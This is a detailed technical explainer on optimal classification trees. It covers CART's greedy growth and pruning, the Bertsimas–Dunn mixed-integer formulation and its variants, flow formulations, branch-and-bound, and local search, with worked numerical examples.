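# Optimal classification trees: how they are trained, what makes them interpretable, and how they are used to explain other classifiers

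## Classification trees and how they are usually grown

A classifier is a rule that assigns a case, such as a patient or a loan application, to one of a fixed set of classes. A classification tree does this through a sequence of yes-or-no tests, where each answer determines the next test and the last answer determines the class. Most programs that build such trees pick the tests one at a time. A program that builds an optimal classification tree chooses all the tests together, looking for the tree with the fewest errors among all trees up to a given size. Dimitris Bertsimas and Jack Dunn published the best-known method of this kind in 2017. It uses mixed-integer optimization, a technique for problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Small trees are appealing because a person can follow them by hand. For the same reason, researchers train small trees to imitate more complicated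 classifiers, hoping the tree will explain what the other model does.

In one example from the late 1970s, researchers at the University of California, San Diego Medical Center followed 215 heart-attack patients and recorded 19 variables for each, as the American Mathematical Society's *How to Grow and Prune a Classification Tree* recounts. They wanted a simple way to identify new patients at risk of dying within 30 days. The resulting tree, described in Penn State's *Tree-based Methods*, uses at most three tests. It first checks whether the patient's lowest systolic blood pressure in the first 24 hours was above 91. If not, it classifies the patient as high-risk without further tests. Otherwise, it checks whether the patient is older than 62.5, and classifies those who aren't as low-risk. Older patients are high-risk if they have sinus tachycardia (a fast heartbeat) and low-risk if they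 don't.

The recorded variables are called features. Each test is called a split and usually compares one feature with a threshold. The end points are called leaves and carry the predicted classes. Depth is the largest number of splits on any path from the top of the tree (the root) to a leaf. The heart-attack tree has three splits, four leaves and depth 3. A tree of depth D can have up to 2^D leaves and 2^D − 1 splits, so a tree of depth 3 can have up to eight leaves and seven splits. Each split cuts the space of possible cases along a line parallel to one of the axes, so each leaf corresponds to a box in that space.

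### Overfitting, and three kinds of data

A tree can overfit, which means it fits its training data too closely. The American Mathematical Society's article shows this with a much-used set of 150 irises from three species. One split on petal length (at 2.45 cm) isolates the first species completely, and a second on petal width (at 1.75 cm) separates the other two fairly well. This small tree misclassifies 4% of the flowers. More splits can reduce the error to zero, but the last two species overlap, and the extra splits mostly record where a few particular flowers fell in the overlap. A new flower is unlikely to follow the same pattern.

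Error on the data used to grow a tree does not reveal overfitting, because adding a split can never raise that error. Analysts therefore divide their data into three parts. They fit trees to the training data, then use the validation data to compare trees of different sizes or trees grown under different settings. They use the test data only after every choice is final, to estimate how the chosen tree will do on new cases. Separate test data are necessary because the chosen tree's validation score is probably due in part to luck.

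With only 215 patients, setting aside a large validation portion leaves too few for training. Cross-validation is the standard way to avoid this. In k-fold cross-validation, the analyst cuts the training data into k parts of roughly equal size. For each candidate setting, the program trains k trees, each time leaving out a different part and scoring the tree on it, so every case is used for validation once. The analyst adds up the errors, picks the setting with the lowest total and retrains on all the training data. Leo Breiman and colleagues, who made the method standard for trees, recommended a k of about 10, so that each trial tree learns from about 90% of the data.

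### CART: grow deep, then prune

Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone described their procedure, CART, in the 1984 book *Classification and Regression Trees*. CART starts with all the training cases at the root and looks for the best single split.

To rank splits, CART needs a measure of how mixed a group of cases is. The usual choice is Gini impurity:

Gini = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²)

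Here p₁ to p_K are the shares of the K classes in the group. A group with only one class has impurity 0, and a half-and-half mix of two classes has impurity 0.5, the maximum for two classes. Another way to read the number is as the chance that two cases drawn at random from the group, with replacement, belong to different classes. The value of a split is the drop in impurity it brings:

gain = Gini(parent) − (share of cases going left × Gini(left)) − (share going right × Gini(right))

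CART computes this gain for every feature and every threshold. Two thresholds with no training case between them produce the same split, so the number of candidate splits is at most the number of cases times the number of features. For the heart-attack data, this limit is 215 × 19, or 4,085.

The program makes the split with the largest gain, then repeats the search separately in each of the two resulting groups. It never changes an earlier split. Computer scientists call such a procedure greedy, and its main advantage is speed. Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024) note in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* that the program can sort the feature values and then scan them once for each layer of the tree, which makes learning a tree about as fast as sorting the data.

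CART keeps splitting until every leaf is pure. Breiman and colleagues rejected the obvious alternative of stopping once the best available gain falls below a threshold, because a split with a small gain can make possible later splits with large ones. The fully grown tree almost certainly overfits, so a second stage prunes it.

This second stage, pruning, looks for the subtree that minimises

R(T) + α × (number of leaves of T)

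where R(T) is the share of training cases that tree T misclassifies and α, the complexity parameter, is a charge for size. (A tree always has one more leaf than it has splits, so a charge per split would pick the same tree.) To prune at a split means to delete everything below it and turn it into a leaf. For each split, CART divides the resulting rise in R by the number of leaves saved. The split with the smallest ratio is the weakest link, and it goes first. Repeating the step gives a nested sequence of ever smaller trees that ends with the root alone, and each tree in the sequence is the best pruned version for some range of α. Cross-validation then picks α. Today's software varies the recipe a little: the documentation in scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, for a widely used Python library, defines R(T) as the total impurity of the leaves in place of their error.

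Each leaf of the final tree takes the majority class of its training cases, unless some mistakes are worse than others, in which case it takes the class with the lowest expected penalty. In the heart-attack study, Breiman and colleagues set the penalties for missing an at-risk patient and for raising a false alarm in the ratio 8 to 3.

### Why impurity and not error

Even when the aim is a tree with few errors, error is a poor guide to choosing the first split. Breiman and colleagues gave an example of two splits that both misclassify 25% of cases, although only one produces a pure group. This can happen with 80 cases, 40 in each class. One split yields groups of 30 against 10 and 10 against 30, while the other yields a group of 20 against 40 and a pure group of 20. Both make 20 errors. The second looks better because only one of its groups needs more splitting, and minimizing Gini impurity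 would select it (0.333 against 0.375).

When classes are unbalanced, a useful split may not reduce the error. Suppose 10 cases out of 100 belong to class 1, and a split sends all 10 into one half and none into the other. Class 0 is still the majority in both halves, so the error stays at 10 cases and the split appears worthless. Gini impurity, however, falls from 0.18 to 0.16. Van der Linden and colleagues explain with a diagram that this happens because the two measures have different shapes. Plotted against the share of class 1, impurity is a curve that bulges upward. If two groups have different shares of class 1, their average impurity lies on a straight line between two points of the curve, and so below it. Error rises in a straight line to a peak and then falls in another. If both groups are on the same side of the peak, their average error lies on the same line, and the gain is zero.

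On 109 datasets, van der Linden and colleagues found that greedy trees grown on Gini impurity or entropy (a similar curved measure) predicted new cases significantly better than greedy trees grown on error. When they chose all the splits together, training on error did best. Impurity therefore compensates for a limitation of greedy methods, which consider only one split at a time.

### Eighty cases that greedy growth gets wrong

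This approach does not always work. Consider 80 cases with three yes-or-no features, x1, x2 and x3, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. A case belongs to class 1 when exactly one of x1 and x2 is 1, a pattern called exclusive or (XOR). The third feature is a useful but unreliable predictor that matches the class in 15 of every 20 cases.

| x1 | x2 | Class | Cases with x3 = 0 | Cases with x3 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
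| 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 15 | 5 |

The root has 40 cases of each class, so its Gini impurity is 0.5. Splitting on either x1 or x2 gives two groups of 40, each with 20 cases of each class, so the impurity stays at 0.5 and the gain is zero. Splitting on x3 gives two groups of 40, each with 30 cases of one class and 10 of the other, which lowers the impurity to 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.375, so greedy growth chooses x3.

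Inside either group, splitting on x1 or x2 produces two groups of 20 with a 15-to-5 mix, the same proportions as before. No second split gains anything, so at depth 2 the tree classifies 60 of the 80 cases correctly (75%). A tree that splits on x1 and then on x2 in both branches also has depth 2, and it classifies all 80 correctly. Greedy growth never finds this tree because its first split gains nothing on its own.

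If the program may make splits with zero gain, it eventually grows a tree in which every leaf is pure. After x3, it splits on x1 or x2, with no immediate benefit, and then on the other. The resulting tree has depth 3 and eight leaves, when four leaves would be enough. It is also misleading, because a reader would see x3 at the top and reasonably conclude that it matters most, when x3 adds nothing once x1 and x2 are known.

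Penn State presents pruning as the remedy for this kind of nearsightedness. Pruning removes the danger of stopping too early, but it can't recover the good four-leaf tree here. Collapsing one of the lowest splits adds 5 errors in 80 and removes one leaf, a ratio of 0.0625. Collapsing everything below one side of the root adds 10 errors and removes three leaves, a ratio of about 0.042. Both sides therefore collapse first, and the sequence goes from eight leaves to two and then to one. The four-leaf tree beats all of these for every α between 0 and 0.125, but pruning never produces it because pruning can't remove the x3 split at the root and keep the splits below it.

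The scikit-learn documentation lists XOR among the concepts that trees "do not express easily". This is true of XOR with many features, because the tree needs a leaf for every combination of their values. With two features, the tree is tiny, and the difficulty comes from the search. Looking two splits ahead would solve the two-feature case but would still fail on a pattern that depends on three features together.

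### Why not search for the best tree?

Breiman and colleagues knew about the problem but grew trees greedily because finding an optimal tree seemed to require too much computation. They wrote in 1984 that "an overall optimal tree growing procedure does not appear feasible" for a dataset of any reasonable size, given the computers of the time.

*Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete* (Hyafil and Rivest, 1976) studies a problem similar to medical diagnosis. Given a list of items and a list of yes-or-no tests, the task is to find the tree that identifies every item with the fewest tests on average. The paper proves that this is as hard as a large family of well-known problems in scheduling, routing and logic. A fast method for any one of these problems would yield fast methods for all of them, where "fast" means that the running time grows no quicker than some fixed power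 of the problem's size. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Problems at least this hard are called NP-hard.

Greedy splitting is not reliable here either. Garey and Graham showed in 1974 that its average cost can exceed the best possible cost by an arbitrarily large factor. The factor can grow without limit only if the number of items does too, because Adler and Heeringa (2005) proved in *Approximating Optimal Decision Trees* that it is never more than ln(n) + 1 for n items.

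Identifying items differs from classifying them because many cases can share a class. Finding the smallest tree that fits labelled training data is therefore a separate problem, and it is harder to approximate. Adler and Heeringa point out that, barring very unlikely discoveries in complexity theory, no fast method can guarantee a tree whose size is within even a constant multiple of ln(n) times that of the smallest tree, where n is now the number of training cases. *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2023) showed that the problem remains hard even when the program can query the class of any case and the tree may misclassify a small fixed share of cases. Queries matter for trees that imitate another model, because the program can run that model on any case to get its class.

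It may still be possible to find the best small tree, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case as problems grow. For a fixed depth D, the number of possible trees grows only as a fixed power of the number of candidate splits. But that power is 2^D − 1, which is 3 at depth 2 and 7 at depth 3. The heart-attack data has up to 4,085 candidates for each split, so trying every combination would mean up to 68 billion trees at depth 2 and up to about 2 × 10²⁵ at depth 3.

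## The optimal tree problem and its mixed-integer formulation

At depth 3, trying every combination of splits is impractical even for 215 patients, but a program can search the trees without listing them all. To make this possible, Bertsimas and Dunn (2017), in *Optimal classification trees*, wrote the problem as a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some of the unknowns must be 0 or 1. Every tree within the size limit corresponds to a solution, and a general-purpose program called a solver looks for the one with the lowest objective value. Bertsimas and Dunn thought the time was right for this approach because solving such mixed-integer problems had become about 800 billion times faster in 25 years, through better algorithms and hardware.

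Models of this kind predate OCT, the model of Bertsimas and Dunn. Alston, Hicks and Validi (2022), in *Mixed Integer Linear Optimization Formulations for Learning Optimal Binary Classification Trees*, trace the first one to Bennett and Blue in 1996, who fixed the shape of the tree and the classes of its leaves in advance. In OCT, the solver chooses both.

### What the solver minimises

The OCT problem is to minimise

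(training errors ÷ baseline) + α × (number of splits)

over all trees of depth at most D in which every leaf receives at least N_min training cases. The baseline comes from the simplest possible rule, which gives every case the most common class. Dividing by it keeps α comparable between large and small datasets. As in CART, α is a charge for size, but here it acts while the solver is choosing the splits and not in a separate pruning stage afterwards.

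In the 80-case example from the previous section, the baseline is 40 errors. The tree that splits on x1 and then on x2 in both branches makes no errors and has an objective value of 3α. A single split on x3 makes 20 errors, for a value of 0.5 + α, and a tree with no splits has a value of 1. The three-split tree has the lowest value when α is below 0.25, the single split when α is between 0.25 and 0.5, and the tree with no splits when α is above 0.5. Greedy growth followed by pruning can find only the last two of these trees.

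"Optimal" means only that no other tree within these limits has a lower cost on these training cases. Changing a limit can change the tree completely. At depth 1, the optimal tree for the 80 cases splits on x3, just as CART does, but at depth 2 (with a small α) the optimal tree does not use x3. Setting N_min to 21 brings x3 back, because it rules out the error-free tree, which has four leaves of 20 cases each. An optimal tree also may not be unique. Here, splitting on x2 and then x1 works as well as the reverse order, so finding x1 at the root is not evidence that it matters more than x2.

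The objective also measures error only on the training data, so an optimal tree can overfit and predict new cases worse than a greedy one. Analysts tune the depth limit, N_min and α on validation data to reduce this risk.

Different objectives may give different optimal trees on the same data, and other researchers have replaced the objective while keeping the tree constraints. *Decision Trees for Decision-Making under the Predict-then-Optimize Framework* (2020) uses OCT's constraints to find the tree whose predictions lead to the best decisions, such as the fastest routes through a road network. Tu, Fan and Wu (2026), in *Generalized Optimal Classification Trees*, maximise measures such as the F1-score, which suits data where one class is rare.

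### The variables

OCT starts from the full tree of the permitted depth. At depth 2, this tree has a root (node 1), two more branch nodes (node 2 on the left and node 3 on the right) and four leaves (nodes 4 to 7, from left to right). A case goes left if its value for the tested feature is below the threshold, and right otherwise. Bertsimas and Dunn rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1.

| Variable | Values | Meaning |
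|---|---|---|
| a_jt | 0 or 1 | 1 if node t tests feature j |
| b_t | 0 to 1 | the threshold at node t |
| d_t | 0 or 1 | 1 if node t splits at all |
| z_it | 0 or 1 | 1 if case i ends in leaf t |
| l_t | 0 or 1 | 1 if leaf t receives any cases |
| c_kt | 0 or 1 | 1 if leaf t carries class k |
| L_t | 0 or more | the number of errors in leaf t |

In these terms, the cost at depth 2 is (L_4 + L_5 + L_6 + L_7) ÷ baseline + α(d_1 + d_2 + d_3).

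Three constraints give the tree its structure. For every branch node t,

a_1t + a_2t + … + a_pt = d_t

where p is the number of features. A node that splits therefore tests exactly one feature, and a node that doesn't split tests none. The threshold satisfies

0 ≤ b_t ≤ d_t

so it is zero at a node without a split. Finally, for every node except the root,

d_t ≤ d_parent(t)

which means that a node can split only if the node above it does. The solver can thus return a tree smaller than the full one by switching off splits from the bottom up.

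### Sending each case to its leaf

The next constraints concern the leaves:

z_i4 + z_i5 + z_i6 + z_i7 = 1 for every case i

z_it ≤ l_t for every case i and leaf t

z_1t + z_2t + … + z_nt ≥ N_min × l_t for every leaf t

Here n is the number of training cases. Every case ends in exactly one leaf, and a leaf holds either no cases or at least N_min of them.

The assignment must also agree with the tests. The sum of a_jm × x_ij over all features j, written a_m·x_i, is case i's value on the feature that node m tests, because only one of the a_jm is 1. If case i ends in leaf t, then a_m·x_i must be below b_m at every node m where the path to t turns left, and at least b_m at every node where it turns right.

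This rule contains a strict inequality, which solvers do not accept. Adding a tiny constant to make it non-strict would be unreliable, because solvers treat numbers that differ by less than a small tolerance as equal. Bertsimas and Dunn use the largest constant that is certain not to exclude a useful split. For each feature j, ε_j is the smallest gap between two different values in the training data, and the condition x_ij < b becomes x_ij + ε_j ≤ b. The solver can still separate two neighbouring values by putting the threshold at the upper one, because the lower value is at least ε_j below it. If some values differ only in a distant decimal place, ε_j is still tiny, and the predict-then-optimize paper recommends rounding features where this would not harm the tree.

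The rule also contains an "if", because the tests on the way to a leaf matter only for the cases that end there. OCT handles this with an extra term that is zero when z_it = 1 and large enough to make the inequality harmless when z_it = 0:

a_m·x_i ≥ b_m − (1 − z_it) where the path to leaf t turns right at m

a_m·(x_i + ε) ≤ b_m + (1 + ε_max)(1 − z_it) where it turns left

Here ε is the vector of the ε_j, and ε_max is its largest entry. The multipliers, known as big-M constants, are as small as they can safely be. Features and thresholds lie between 0 and 1, so b_m can exceed a_m·x_i by at most 1, and a_m·(x_i + ε) can exceed b_m by at most 1 + ε_max.

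### One case, four leaves

This example uses one of the 15 cases with x1 = 0, x2 = 1 and x3 = 1, which belongs to class 1, and the tree that tests x1 at node 1 and x2 at nodes 2 and 3. All features are 0 or 1, so every ε_j is 1 and every threshold has to be 1. The table shows the result of trying to put the case in each leaf by setting the corresponding z to 1.

| Leaf | Path | Inequality at the first node | Inequality at the second node | Possible? |
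|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | left, left | 0 + 1 ≤ 1, true | 1 + 1 ≤ 1, false | No |
| 5 | left, right | 0 + 1 ≤ 1, true | 1 ≥ 1, true | Yes |
| 6 | right, left | 0 ≥ 1, false | 1 + 1 ≤ 1, false | No |
| 7 | right, right | 0 ≥ 1, false | 1 ≥ 1, true | No |

Only leaf 5 is possible, and the four z values must add up to 1, so z_i5 = 1. The other leaves have z = 0, which satisfies their inequalities. For leaf 4, the false statement 2 ≤ 1 becomes 2 ≤ 1 + 2, and for leaves 6 and 7, 0 ≥ 1 becomes 0 ≥ 1 − 1.

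### A slip in the published constraints

The predict-then-optimize paper found a mistake in how OCT treats a node that doesn't split. Such a node has a_m = 0 and b_m = 0, which Bertsimas and Dunn intended to send every case to the right, because going left would require 0 < 0. But the ε that replaces the strict inequality is multiplied by a_m, so that term is also zero and the condition for going left becomes 0 ≤ 0. Cases can therefore go left or right.

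This matters if a programmer copies the constraints literally. The solver could switch off every split, put the 40 cases of class 0 in leaf 4 and the 40 cases of class 1 in leaf 5, and reach an objective value of zero on the 80 cases. The tree would be useless as a classifier because no test would separate the two groups.

Replacing the bounds on the threshold with 1 − d_t ≤ b_t ≤ 1 fixes the problem. A node without a split then has a threshold of 1, so the condition for going right becomes 0 ≥ 1 and every case goes left. *Strong Optimal Classification Trees* (Aghaei, Gómez and Vayanos, 2021) restates OCT for yes-or-no features and avoids the problem by keeping the constant outside the product with a_m. Going left through an unsplit node would then require 0 ≤ −1, so every case goes right, as originally intended.

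### Counting the errors

Let N_t be the number of cases in leaf t and N_kt the number of those that belong to class k. Both are sums of z variables. A leaf that carries class k misclassifies N_t − N_kt cases, and the solver should pick the class that makes this smallest. OCT expresses the choice with

c_1t + c_2t + … + c_Kt = l_t

L_t ≥ N_t − N_kt − n(1 − c_kt) for every class k

L_t ≤ N_t − N_kt + n × c_kt for every class k

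where K is the number of classes. The first line gives one class to each leaf in use. In the second, the last term disappears for the chosen class, so L_t is at least the true number of errors. For every other class, subtracting n makes the right-hand side zero or less, and the inequality has no effect. Here n is another big-M constant.

Leaf 5 in the example holds 20 cases, all of class 1. If the leaf is assigned class 1, the second line gives L_5 ≥ 20 − 20 = 0. If it is assigned class 0, the line gives L_5 ≥ 20 − 0 = 20. Because the solver is minimising, it picks class 1 and sets L_5 to 0. Aghaei and colleagues note that the third line is redundant because minimising the objective already makes L_t as small as the second line allows.

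### How large the model is

A tree of depth D fitted to n cases needs n × 2^D z variables, one for each pair of a case and a leaf. With 1,000 cases and depth 4, that is 16,000 variables. Each pair also needs one routing inequality for every node on the path to the leaf, which makes 64,000 inequalities. Adding a level of depth or doubling the number of cases doubles the number of z variables.

Far fewer variables define the tree than assign patients to leaves. For the heart-attack data at depth 2, there are 19 × 3 = 57 feature-selection variables, 3 thresholds and 3 split indicators, compared with 215 × 4 = 860 assignment variables. The splits determine each patient's leaf, so the model needs the assignment variables only to connect the splits to the number of errors.

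### OCT-H: splits on several features

A tree whose splits are parallel to the axes has to approximate a sloping boundary with a staircase, which can be clumsy. In OCT-H, the second model of Bertsimas and Dunn, a split compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. This cuts the space of cases along a hyperplane, which is a line with two features and a plane with three.

The change to the model is small. The a_jt no longer have to be 0 or 1 and can take any value from −1 to 1, with

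|a_1t| + |a_2t| + … + |a_pt| ≤ d_t

(Absolute values are not linear, but the modeller can replace each one with an extra variable that is at least a_jt and at least −a_jt.) The weighted sum now lies between −1 and 1, as does the threshold, so the two can differ by up to 2 and the big-M constants grow accordingly. The gaps ε_j no longer help, because weighted sums of different cases can be arbitrarily close together. A small fixed constant μ takes their place:

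a_m·x_i ≥ b_m − 2(1 − z_it) where the path turns right

a_m·x_i + μ ≤ b_m + (2 + μ)(1 − z_it) where it turns left

OCT-H penalizes each feature used in a split, because a penalty of α per split would be the same for a split on all 19 features as for a split on one. A new variable s_jt is 1 if node t uses feature j and 0 otherwise. The constraint −s_jt ≤ a_jt ≤ s_jt forces the weight a_jt to zero when s_jt = 0, and the penalty becomes α times the sum of all the s_jt. For a tree with one feature per split, this is the same penalty as in OCT.

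Two hyperplane splits are enough to classify all 80 cases correctly. The first tests whether ½x1 + ½x2 is below ¼, which isolates the cases where both features are 0. The second tests whether the same sum is below ¾, which isolates those where both are 1. Each split uses two features, so the tree's penalty is 4α. The ordinary tree has three splits on one feature each, for a penalty of 3α, so OCT-H selects it. If the penalty were per split instead, OCT-H would select the hyperplane tree.

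Hyperplane splits make the search much harder for a greedy method, because finding even the single hyperplane with the fewest errors is NP-hard. They make much less difference for the solver. Letting a_jt take fractional values removes p integer variables per node, the penalty adds p new ones, the s_jt, and the assignment variables stay the same. OCT-H is therefore no harder than OCT in the sense that it has the same kind of constraints and the same number of integer variables. Running times may still differ, because the solver has many more possible splits to rule out.

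Any OCT tree is also available to OCT-H, unless it contains a split narrower than μ. At a given depth, the best OCT-H tree therefore makes no more training errors than the best OCT tree, though its splits are usually harder to read.

### Why big-M constants make optimality hard to prove

A solver first solves the relaxation, an easier problem in which every variable restricted to 0 or 1 may take any value from 0 to 1. Every tree is still a solution of the relaxation, so the relaxation's minimum is a lower bound on the objective value of any tree. To certify that a tree is optimal, the solver must raise this bound, by fixing variables and solving further relaxations, until it meets the tree's objective value.

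Two formulations can describe the same trees but have very different relaxations. A formulation is strong if its relaxation's minimum is close to the best tree's objective value, and weak if the minimum is far below it.

OCT's relaxation is as weak as it could be. Put all 80 cases in one leaf, make no splits, and label the leaf half class 0 and half class 1, so that both c variables are ½. For each class, the error constraint becomes

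L ≥ 80 − 40 − 80 × (1 − ½) = 0

and the relaxed model counts no errors at all. The same trick works for any dataset. If a share q_k of the cases belongs to class k, setting c_k = q_k gives L ≥ n − nq_k − n(1 − q_k) = 0 for every class. The first lower bound is always zero, whatever the data look like. Aghaei and colleagues found the same in practice when they solved the relaxation for 2,400 test problems, and OCT's bound was zero in every one.

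The routing constraints have a similar defect. For yes-or-no features, the condition for going left at node m simplifies to

(sum of a_jm over the features j where x_ij = 0) ≥ 2z_it − 1

When z_it = 1, node m must test a feature on which the case has the value 0. But when z_it = ½, the right-hand side is 0 and the condition holds whichever feature the node tests, so half of the case can go left even if the test should send all of it right.

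Verwer and Zhang's 2019 model, BinOCT, uses far fewer variables and constraints than OCT, but its bound was also zero in all 2,400 problems. Aghaei and colleagues report that neither model consistently outperforms the other.

### The flow formulation

Aghaei and colleagues show how to tighten OCT step by step when all features are yes-or-no. They start by replacing 2z_it − 1 with z_it in the condition above. The two versions are equivalent when z_it is 0 or 1, because both require a sum of 1 when z_it is 1 and are always true when it is 0. When z_it is ½, the new version requires a sum of at least ½, while the old one requires only at least 0.

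The formulation then combines the conditions for the leaves on each side of a node. At depth 2, for example, leaves 4 and 5 are both to the left of the root. If the features that send case i left have a total weight of only 1/2 at the root, separate conditions would still allow half of the case in each leaf. The combined condition limits the total, z_i4 + z_i5, to that weight, which is the sum of a_j1 over the features where x_ij = 0.

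The last step removes n from the error count. A new variable records whether case i is correctly classified at leaf t. It cannot exceed z_it or the c variable for the case's class at that leaf. A leaf labelled half one class and half the other can now classify each case at most half correctly, so the single leaf with 80 cases has 40 errors instead of zero.

After the removal of redundant variables, the result looks like a network of pipes. A source feeds the root, each branch node feeds its two children, and every leaf feeds a common sink. Each case has one unit of flow available, subject to four rules:

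- At a branch node, the flow that comes in equals the flow that goes out.
- The flow to the left child is at most the sum of a_jm over features where the case has the value 0.
- The flow to the right child is at most the same sum over features where it has the value 1.
- The flow from a leaf to the sink is at most the c variable for the case's true class.

In a real tree, all these capacities are 0 or 1. The open pipes lead from the source to the leaf that the case reaches, and the last pipe to the sink is open only if that leaf assigns the correct class. Each case therefore contributes one unit of flow if it is classified correctly and none otherwise. Maximising the total flow maximises the number of correct classifications, and the formulation needs no big-M constants.

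The 80-case example shows the difference for a tree with exactly one split. The best such tree tests x3 and makes 20 errors. OCT's relaxation still gives zero errors, because it can split on x3 and label each leaf half class 0 and half class 1. The flow relaxation's optimal solution assigns one third of the split to each feature and labels the left leaf two-thirds class 0 and the right leaf two-thirds class 1. The total flow is then 63⅓, which leaves 16⅔ errors. Since the number of errors must be whole, this bound proves before any further search that every one-split tree makes at least 17.

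The gain is not always so large. The flow relaxation gave a bound above zero in 44% of the 2,400 test problems, so it started no better than OCT in the other 56%. But on the 115 problems that every method solved to optimality, the solver still examined fewer subproblems with the flow formulation, an average of 4,480 compared with 11,449 for OCT.

Aghaei and colleagues published *Strong Optimal Classification Trees* in *Operations Research* in 2025. Its abstract claims a stronger relaxation only for binary data, a qualification missing from the preprint's abstract, and reports a speed-up of 29 times over earlier mixed-integer methods. The restriction matters for measurements such as blood pressure, which the flow formulation, unlike OCT, can use only after an analyst turns each threshold into a separate yes-or-no column. For the heart-attack data, this could mean about 4,000 columns in place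 of 19 features. Grouping values into a few bins reduces the number of columns, but the tree is then optimal only among trees that split at the edges of the bins.

Alston and colleagues propose two more flow formulations and two based on cuts (sets of pipes whose removal separates the source from the sink), and prove theoretical improvements on the relaxation of Aghaei and colleagues. Tu and colleagues make the flow model smaller by merging training cases that have the same features and class and giving each merged case a weight, which doesn't change the optimal tree. The 80 cases in the example would become eight. In a sepsis dataset with about 110,000 cases, only 140 are distinct once the features are made binary, so the part of the model that tracks individual cases shrinks by a factor of nearly 800.

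## How the search for the best tree is carried out

To solve the OCT model, a solver uses branch-and-bound, which tracks an upper and a lower bound on the lowest possible objective value. The upper bound is the objective value of the best tree found so far, and it falls whenever the solver finds a better one. The lower bound comes from the relaxation and rises as the solver fixes variables. When the bounds are equal, the solver has a certificate of optimality, which is a proof that no better tree exists within the limits set. The optimality gap is the difference between the bounds as a share of the upper bound.

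The solver fixes a variable by dividing the problem into two subproblems, one for each value, and solves the relaxation of each. If a subproblem's relaxed minimum is no lower than the upper bound, it contains no better tree, so the solver discards it. Otherwise, the solver divides the subproblem again. The overall lower bound is the smallest relaxed minimum among the subproblems still open.

In the 80-case example at depth 2 with α = 0.1, the solver might already have found the error-free tree with three splits, whose value is 0.3. One subproblem covers the case where the root doesn't split. Its relaxed minimum is 0 because the single leaf can still be half class 0 and half class 1. This is below 0.3, so the solver can't discard the subproblem yet and divides it again by fixing the leaf's class. Either class gives 40 errors and a value of 1, which is above 0.3, so the solver discards both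 parts.

Bertsimas and Dunn plotted the two bounds for a real dataset, Wine, which has 178 cases and 13 features. At depth 2, the solver found the best tree after 270 seconds but needed another 1,360 seconds to prove it was optimal. When they gave the solver CART's tree as a starting solution, called a warm start, the two times fell to 105 and 230 seconds. A warm start lowers the upper bound from the outset, so the solver can discard subproblems that it would otherwise have to divide.

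### Trees without a certificate

For problems larger than the Wine dataset at depth 2, Bertsimas and Dunn stopped the solver at a time limit, usually between 30 minutes and two hours for OCT, and kept the best tree found so far. They acknowledged that most of their trees were not proven optimal. Van der Linden and colleagues note that the 2017 runs did not converge beyond 100 cases or depth 2, and they consider several of the paper's claims uncertain for that reason.

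A tree from an unfinished run may be optimal, but the solver has not proved it. The tree's training objective is guaranteed only to be at least as good as the warm start's. The lower bound can also limit how far the tree is from the best one, but OCT's lower bound starts at zero and often stays there. Brita, van der Linden and Demirović reran OCT on 16 datasets for their 2025 paper *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound*, using a warm start from CART and up to eight processor threads. After four hours at depth 2, OCT had not proved a tree optimal for any of the datasets. On 11 of them the gap was still 100%, so the solver had not ruled out a tree with no errors.

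The Wine run suggests a more favourable reading, that the solver finds the best tree early but fails to prove it is the best. Brita and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they traced the progress of their own, much faster algorithm on four datasets at depth 4. On three of them, it found a good tree early and spent most of its time on the proof. On the fourth, the last improvement came late. But all these runs finished, and a run that stalls may behave differently.

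Tu and Fan (2026), in *An Exact Junction-Tree Extended Formulation for Optimal Classification Trees*, provide a more direct test by running methods that stalled and methods that finished on the same 11 datasets. With ten minutes per problem and no penalty on splits, BendersOCT, a solver that Aghaei and colleagues built on their flow formulation, did not prove any of its depth-3 trees optimal. Its trees misclassified an average of 23.2% of the training cases, compared with 23.5% for CART and 21.9% for the true optimum. The unfinished search had closed only about a seventh of the gap between CART and the best tree. This shows that an integer-programming run that ends without proving optimality can return a tree only slightly better than a greedy one. It does not show that the 2017 trees were equally far from optimal, because these datasets have up to 786,363 cases, far more than those of 2017,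 and the time limit was shorter.

If the solver stopped early and its tree does no better than CART's greedy tree, optimal trees may offer no advantage on those data, or the solver may not have found an optimal tree.

### Local search

Another approach is to give up proving that a tree is optimal and spend all the time looking for better trees. Dunn (2018) developed a local search of this kind for trees with single-feature or hyperplane splits in the MIT doctoral thesis *Optimal trees for prediction and prescription*. The group's later software is based on this search.

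The program begins with a random tree and visits its nodes one at a time. At each node, it holds the rest of the tree fixed and looks for a change that lowers the objective, such as changing the split, replacing a leaf with a split, or replacing a split with a leaf. It stops when no change at any single node helps. It then repeats the process from many other random trees and keeps the best result.

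In the 80-case example, suppose a random tree tests x3 at the root and x1 at both nodes below, and makes 20 errors. The program revisits the root and tries each feature there, keeping the two x1 splits and recomputing the classes of the leaves. With x2 at the root, the tree makes no errors. Greedy growth can't make this change because it never returns to an earlier split.

Local search can get stuck too. The tree that CART's pruning leaves, with a single split on x3, also makes 20 errors. Removing that split, or splitting on x1 or x2 instead, raises the errors to 40. Adding one split below it doesn't reduce the errors and adds α to the penalty. No single change improves the tree, although a tree with three splits would make no errors. The program therefore needs many different starting points.

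Local search scales well because it doesn't compute a lower bound and each step resembles a step of CART. However, it can't prove that its tree is the best or determine how far from the best it might be. Using more starting points improves the odds of finding the best tree but doesn't prove that the search has found it. Dunn's abstract nevertheless describes the trees as optimal. In a later MIT thesis supervised by Bertsimas, *A Simulated Annealing Approach to Designing Optimal Decision Trees*, Sujichantararat more carefully calls them locally optimal and notes that the method doesn't guarantee global optimality.

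### Dynamic programming

Dynamic programming also proves that a tree is optimal, but it uses an algorithm designed for trees instead of a general-purpose solver. Researchers applied it to decision trees as early as the 1970s, and in the past two decades they have combined it with the bounds used in branch-and-bound. Van der Linden's dissertation at Delft University of Technology, *Optimal Decision Trees* (2026), surveys and extends these methods.

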